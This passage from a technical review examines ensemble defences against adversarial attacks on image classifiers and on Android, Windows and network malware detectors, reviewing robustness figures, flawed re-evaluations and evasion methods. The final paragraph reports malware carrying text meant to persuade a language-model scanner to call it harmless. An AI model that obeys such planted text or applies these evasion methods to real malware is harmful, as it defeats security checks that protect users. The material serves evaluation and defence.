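An ensemble can also be built from the layers of a single network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) did this by training a linear classifier on the output of each layer. An attack on the last layer's classifier mostly left the earlier layers' predictions intact. For example, when an image of a dog was altered so that the final classifier labelled it a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still labelled it a dog.

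They added two other ideas. The network receives four copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The other addition, CrossMax, is a rule for combining the layers' scores that should prevent a few fooled layers from deciding the result:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
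2. For each label, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. Use the third-highest score for each label, or the median if the members are separate networks of equal quality.

Suppose three networks look at a cat, and an attack has fooled only the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Cat after step 1 | Dog after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Network 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
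| Network 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 4 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −1 |

The plain average chooses "dog" because of one extreme score. With CrossMax, "cat" wins by 0 to −1. (Step 2 has no effect here, because the highest score for each label is already 0.)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, at ε = 8/255. Their best ensembles combined three networks, each with its own ensemble of layers. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with light adversarial training. The best results on a public ranking at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%, both from adversarially trained networks.

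The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images. A result of 78% on so few images has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the lead over 73.71% could be due to chance. The lead on CIFAR-100 was larger and based on 512 images.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also gave a less direct argument for the model's robustness. When they altered images to fool the model, the changes often looked to a person like the object named by the new label, as if fooling the model required drawing that object instead of adding meaningless noise. They proposed that a model with this property will also be robust.

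### The re-evaluation and the reply

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. Their plots of the model's loss around an image showed a surface full of spikes, where a gradient attack easily gets stuck. Most of the spikes came from the random noise.

They also tested the original attack on a version of the model whose last layer they had retrained so that every image had a misclassified image nearby. A sound attack should always find one, but this attack did so only 60% of the time.

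They then trained the defence with its designers' code and strengthened the attack step by step. Each result averages ten runs on 100 images at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
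| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

For CIFAR-10, preparing the attack on a substitute that replaced CrossMax with a plain average made the largest difference. CrossMax had protected the model largely by making its gradient hard to follow. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered this possibility, but concluded from tests of different versions of CrossMax that such gradient masking was very unlikely.

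The first version of the re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but its attack contained a mistake. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round it applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image. After 20 rounds, a pixel could therefore have changed by as much as 160/255.

Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and corrected their results. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which also includes attacks by a second group that had evaluated the defence independently. To avoid a similar mistake, they saved the altered images and used a separate program to check them against the originals.

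Fort (2025) replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a stronger version of the model, using all 54 layers of its network, had a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. This figure, which he called preliminary, does not contradict the 13.8% in the table, because the models and attacks were different. It also does not support the original claim of 48%, which was based on AutoAttack.

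Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If a change makes a small, blurry photograph look like something else, the model's answer is reasonable. But two images and a restricted choice of labels are little evidence of how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found meaningful changes in some of their own altered images but not in others.

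## Ensembles of malware detectors under adaptive attack

Altered malware, unlike an altered photograph, still has to run and do harm. Many of the features that detectors use, such as permissions, are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them by small amounts. These limits could make an ensemble of malware detectors harder to evade than the image results suggest. They also make robustness harder to measure, because many studies alter only the list of features and never build the program.

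### From features back to files

A detector first turns a file z into a list of features x = φ(z). An attacker who targets the features searches for a list x′ that the detector mislabels. To use x′, the attacker needs a file z′ that still works and whose features φ(z′) are close to x′, but there may be no such file.

Suppose a detector describes a network connection by its number of packets, its total bytes and its average packet size. A malicious connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so the average is 500. An attack on the features might lower the average to 300 without changing the other two values, but no real connection could have that combination. The attacker could instead reach an average of 300 by adding 10 packets of 100 bytes each, which would bring the connection to 20 packets and 6,000 bytes.

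*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), a platform for testing security classifiers, sorts network features into groups. It changes the features that an attacker can set independently, recalculates those that depend on them, and leaves the rest alone. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) uses a simpler rule for Android apps, with a permitted range for each feature. Its attacker can add permissions or components and hide some calls to system functions, but cannot directly change the features that depend on others. The rule ignores most links between features, which Li and Li consider acceptable because most of the features they used are independent.

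Yes-or-no features also interfere with gradient attacks. A gradient step may raise a feature from 0 to 0.4, but the attacker has to round this to 0 or 1, which can cancel the change. Rounding the timing of network packets nearly cancelled the effect of Bunzel and Siwakoti's attack on an autoencoder.

### Android detectors trained on a mixture of attacks

Li and Li trained neural networks on two collections of Android apps. One combined Drebin's malicious apps with 42,333 benign ones. The other came from the Androzoo archive and contained 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from the second half of 2017. Each app had 10,000 yes-or-no features of the kind Drebin's linear detector uses.

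They tried 26 attacks on 800 malicious apps from each collection. The strongest were what they call mixtures of attacks. The attacker runs four versions of projected gradient descent on the same app, each taking steps differently, and keeps the result that most increases the detector's loss. The attacker can then repeat this from that result, for up to five rounds. One version can often make progress where another gets stuck. The strongest mixture also included the 2013 attack by Biggio, Corona and colleagues that rewards resemblance to benign examples.

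The same mixture, with one round, served as a defence. Li and Li trained a detector F to minimise the average over the training apps of

L(F(x), y) + max L(F(h(x)), y),

where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over the attacks h in the mixture. The detector thus learns from each app and from the most damaging altered version that the attacks can find.

They trained a single network this way, and also an ensemble of five networks that outputs a weighted average of its members' scores. A second, "diversified" ensemble had an extra term in its training objective. Four of its members each received apps altered by a different attack, and the fifth received unaltered apps.

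### Separating training from combination

The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught and the share of benign apps it wrongly flagged. Comparing an ordinary network with a single network trained on the mixture shows the gain from training on attacks, and comparing that single network with the ensembles shows the gain from combining networks.

| | Ordinary network | Single network, trained on attacks | Ensemble, trained on attacks | Diversified ensemble, trained on attacks |
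|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drebin** | | | | |
| Benign apps flagged | 0.32% | 3.66% | 4.96% | 3.69% |
| No attack | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Mixture, one round | 0% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Mixture, repeated | 0% | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| Strongest mixture | 0% | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
| **Androzoo** | | | | |
| Benign apps flagged | 0.48% | 2.13% | 4.32% | 3.65% |
| No attack | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
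| Mixture, one round | 22.6% | 42.3% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Mixture, repeated | 22.6% | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| Strongest mixture | 0.6% | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |

Training on attacks helped in every case, but it made the detectors much more likely to flag benign apps. On the Drebin data, the single network trained on attacks flagged about one benign app in 27, more than eleven times as many as the ordinary network.

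Combining networks had mixed results. On the Drebin data, the diversified ensemble and the single trained network flagged almost the same share of benign apps, so their detection rates can be compared fairly. The ensemble caught 8.5 percentage points more malware under the one-round mixture, the attack both had trained on. When the attacker repeated the procedure, the ensemble caught about 12 points less than the single network. Testing only against the training attack would therefore have given the wrong ranking for a stronger attacker.

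On the Androzoo data, both ensembles did much better than the single network under all three mixtures, but they also flagged 1.7 to 2 times as many benign apps, so part of the gain may come from flagging apps more readily. Li and Li did not compare the detectors at equal false positive rates. They also did not test an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks, so their results do not isolate the effect of combining networks.

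### When averaging can help

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble improves robustness when its members are already robust enough. They support this with a theorem about the average squared difference between a detector's scores and those of an ideal detector. If the members' errors are not negatively correlated, the error of an ensemble of l members satisfies

error of the ensemble ≥ (error of the best member) / l.

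Five members could therefore reduce the error to no less than a fifth of the best member's. The theorem limits how much an ensemble can help, but does not guarantee that it will help. If three members have uncorrelated errors of 1, 2 and 2, the best weights give an ensemble error of 1/(1 + ½ + ½) = 0.5, compared with the theorem's limit of 0.33. Correlated errors would make the result worse.

The experiments fit the conclusion only partly. The ensemble tended to do better than the single network against attacks with few steps and worse against attacks with many. But the single trained network resisted the repeated mixture much better on Drebin than on Androzoo, and it was on Androzoo that the ensembles helped. Separate detection rates for the ensembles' members would settle whether those members were more robust on Androzoo, but Li and Li do not report them.

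The diversified ensemble was also less diverse than the plain one by Li and Li's own measure. On apps altered by the strongest mixture, the average correlation between two members' scores was 0.39 in the diversified ensemble and 0.18 in the plain one. On apps altered to imitate benign ones, it was 0.56 and 0.40. Yet the diversified ensemble was more robust than the plain one against the strongest mixture on the Drebin data. Correlation may be a poor guide to robustness here because it does not reflect errors that all members share. If an attack lowers every member's score by the same amount, the average score falls by that amount but the correlation does not change.

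### Attacks prepared on other detectors

The ensembles caught more malware when the attacker prepared it on a substitute detector instead of the ensemble itself. Li and Li tested this by attacking each of their six detectors with apps prepared on the other five. The table shows the share of malware caught under the strongest mixture of attacks, depending on which detector the attacker had used to prepare it.

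| | Single network, trained on attacks | Ensemble, trained on attacks | Diversified ensemble, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, on the target | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
| Drebin, on the other detectors | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Androzoo, on the target | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Androzoo, on the other detectors | 85.6% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

On the Drebin data, the ensembles were more robust than the single network to transferred attacks but less robust to direct ones. DVERGE's image classifiers showed a similar pattern. For the detectors trained on attacks, robustness depended more on the attacker's knowledge than on whether the detector used one network or five.

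Li and Li also tried a mimicry attack, which needs no gradient, using 30 benign apps as examples to imitate for each malicious one. On the Androzoo data, this reduced the single trained network's detection rate to 22.9% and the two ensembles' rates to 48.9% and 46.3%. On the Drebin data, all three detectors caught between 77% and 83%. Li and Li suggest that malicious and benign apps had more similar features in the Androzoo collection, which would make imitation easier.

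These detection rates do not measure how hard a detector is to evade. On the Drebin data, the strongest mixture changed an average of 45 features to attack the diversified ensemble and 2,600 to attack the ordinary network. The ordinary network was not necessarily harder to evade, because the attacker tried to increase the loss as much as possible and did not stop at the smallest successful change.

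### Do the altered apps still work?

Li and Li rebuilt the 800 Drebin apps after attacking the diversified ensemble, and checked ten of them in an emulator. Two did not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran after the attack, two installed but did not run, and three could not be installed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the successful evasions in the tables may not correspond to working malware, and that the detectors may be more robust in practice than they appear.

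Li and Li also submitted the 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, an online service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners on each file. VirusTotal is in effect a very large ensemble whose members come from competing companies. About 99% of the original apps were detected by at least 24 scanners, while most of the altered ones were detected by fewer than 25. The changes barely affected some well-known scanners, and although others missed many of the altered apps, no altered app evaded every scanner.

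Under a logical OR, which blocks an app if any scanner flags it, VirusTotal would have stopped all 800. But a single alarm is weak evidence when so many scanners can each make mistakes, and Li and Li counted an app as malicious only if at least five scanners flagged it. The drop in detections is also hard to interpret if many of the altered apps were broken, because a scanner that accepts a program that cannot run has not necessarily missed a threat.

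Some attacks changed the app files directly, using an obfuscation tool that disguises code without reference to any detector. When the tool applied four techniques together to Androzoo apps, the ordinary network caught 13.8%, the single trained network 48.3%, and the ensembles 100% and 96.6%. This is the ensembles' largest advantage in the study, but the percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 29 apps, and the ensembles' higher false positive rates again favour them in the comparison.

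Li and Li estimated which features mattered most to the diversified ensemble's decisions on the Drebin data. The top 20 included a component that displays advertisements, which is a poor indicator of whether an app is malicious. They conclude that the hardened detector gained robustness partly by using weaker evidence, and lost some ordinary accuracy as a result. The spam filters and the linear Android detector with evenly spread weights showed a similar tradeoff. The strongest mixture of attacks still frequently altered 8 of the top 20 features.

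### CARE's comparison of twelve detectors

Li and Li's ensembles contained only neural networks, while Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of neural networks, of decision trees, and of both. Their tasks were network intrusion detection, Windows malware, malicious links on Twitter, and encrypted traffic from Android malware. A fifth data set contained complete Windows programs.

They distinguish three attackers besides the black-box attacker, who works on a substitute model. A "transparent-box" attacker knows both the model and its defences, while a white-box attacker may know only the model. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as its features, and can query it.

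The most detailed comparison uses the intrusion data, which has 80 features. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within a fixed limit on how much they could change the input. ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the model, and HopSkipJump uses only the labels the model returns. Zhang and colleagues tried up to twelve attacks on each detector, and the last column gives the highest success rate among them.

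| Detector | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.3% | 76.6% | 99.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39.2% | 65.6% | 98.5% |
| Decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 13.7% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Boosted trees | 22.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Tree ensemble | 50.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble | 49.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

Under the ZOO attack alone, the tree ensemble was much harder to evade than a single decision tree, while the neural ensemble was much easier to evade than a single network. Both differences nearly disappear if the attacker can choose the best method for each target. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining models does not guarantee robustness, and these counterexamples are enough to support that.

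With success rates this high, the limit on change was too loose to show whether one detector required more change than another, so the comparison does not show that ensembles are useless. Random forests and boosted trees are also ensembles, so several rows compare one ensemble with another. Only the decision tree and the neural network are single models.

### How adaptive was the adaptive attack?

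Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that combines the changes suggested by several methods. If method i suggests the change δᵢ, the attack applies

δ = Σ wᵢ δᵢ,

and an automatic search adjusts the weights wᵢ to fool the target as often as possible. This attack succeeded against the ensembles more than half the time. A version prepared on several substitute models also had an average success rate above 50% across five targets.

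The search in CARE adjusts the proportions of existing attacks, which is a narrower kind of adaptation than designing an attack for each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did for image classifiers. A detector could therefore withstand the search and still fail against an attack designed for its particular way of combining models.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called "robust ensemble adversarial training". "Ensemble" refers to the attacks used in training, and a single classifier could be trained the same way. The method searches for the mixture of training attacks that maximises the share of inputs on which the detector withstands every attack in the set. On the Windows malware data, a detector trained this way stopped 91.0% of inputs from its most damaging attack, compared with 14.7% for one trained on an equal mixture of attacks and 0.6% for one trained on the strongest attack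 for each input.

The paper reports the same three figures for the adaptive attack. On all four data sets, the adaptive attack did exactly as well against each defence as the best single attack. The test therefore shows that the defence withstood six known attacks, but adds no evidence about how it would perform against an attacker who goes beyond them.

For all 18 combinations of attack and training method, the results for encrypted Android traffic and Twitter links differ by a whole number of percentage points, as with 75.75% and 85.75%. Independent measurements on two data sets would almost never produce this pattern. In the earlier comparison, many results for three other kinds of neural network also differ by whole numbers of percentage points from those in the table's first row. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on either pattern, so other researchers would need to repeat the measurements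 before anyone relied on them.

A separate test of ordinary adversarial training compared a neural network, boosted trees and the three ensembles. All five stopped over 95% of altered inputs after training on the attack used to alter them. This agrees with Li and Li's results in that single models benefited greatly from training on attacks, without being combined.

The tests of ensembles altered features without producing working files or network traffic. Zhang and colleagues attacked one detector with real Windows programs, but that detector was a single neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The most damaging attack reduced the network's detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. They acknowledge that altering features cannot fully replace attacks on real files, and that their limit on how much features can change ignores how much harder some are to alter than others.

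### Official guidance

NIST's voluntary guidelines on attacks against machine learning, finalised in 2025, classify adaptive attacks as white-box because the attacker knows about the defences as well as the model. By this standard, Li and Li's direct attacks are more relevant to a worst-case evaluation than their transferred ones, even though the ensembles looked better against the transferred attacks.

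NIST also warns that many defences are "empirical and limited in nature". Designers adopt them because they seem to work, without the security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, and new attacks may defeat them. NIST adds that security applications need both very few missed attacks and very few false alarms. On unaltered apps, Li and Li's hardened detectors missed very few malicious apps but raised too many false alarms.

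MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists "Use Ensemble Methods" as a mitigation. The evidence from malware detection best supports this advice for attacks prepared on other models, and only when the ensemble's members were also trained on attacks. Attacks prepared on other models are a real concern for defenders. MITRE lists training a substitute model as one way to prepare an attack, and notes that some of this preparation can happen offline, where the defender has little chance of interfering.

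The catalogue also records a case from June 2025, in which Check Point Research found a malware prototype containing text that seemed intended to persuade a language model to report the file as harmless. The text did not fool the models that the researchers tested. It would have no obvious effect on a detector that counts permissions or system calls, so an ensemble that combines such a detector with a language model could still catch the file, provided that an alarm from one member is enough to flag it.
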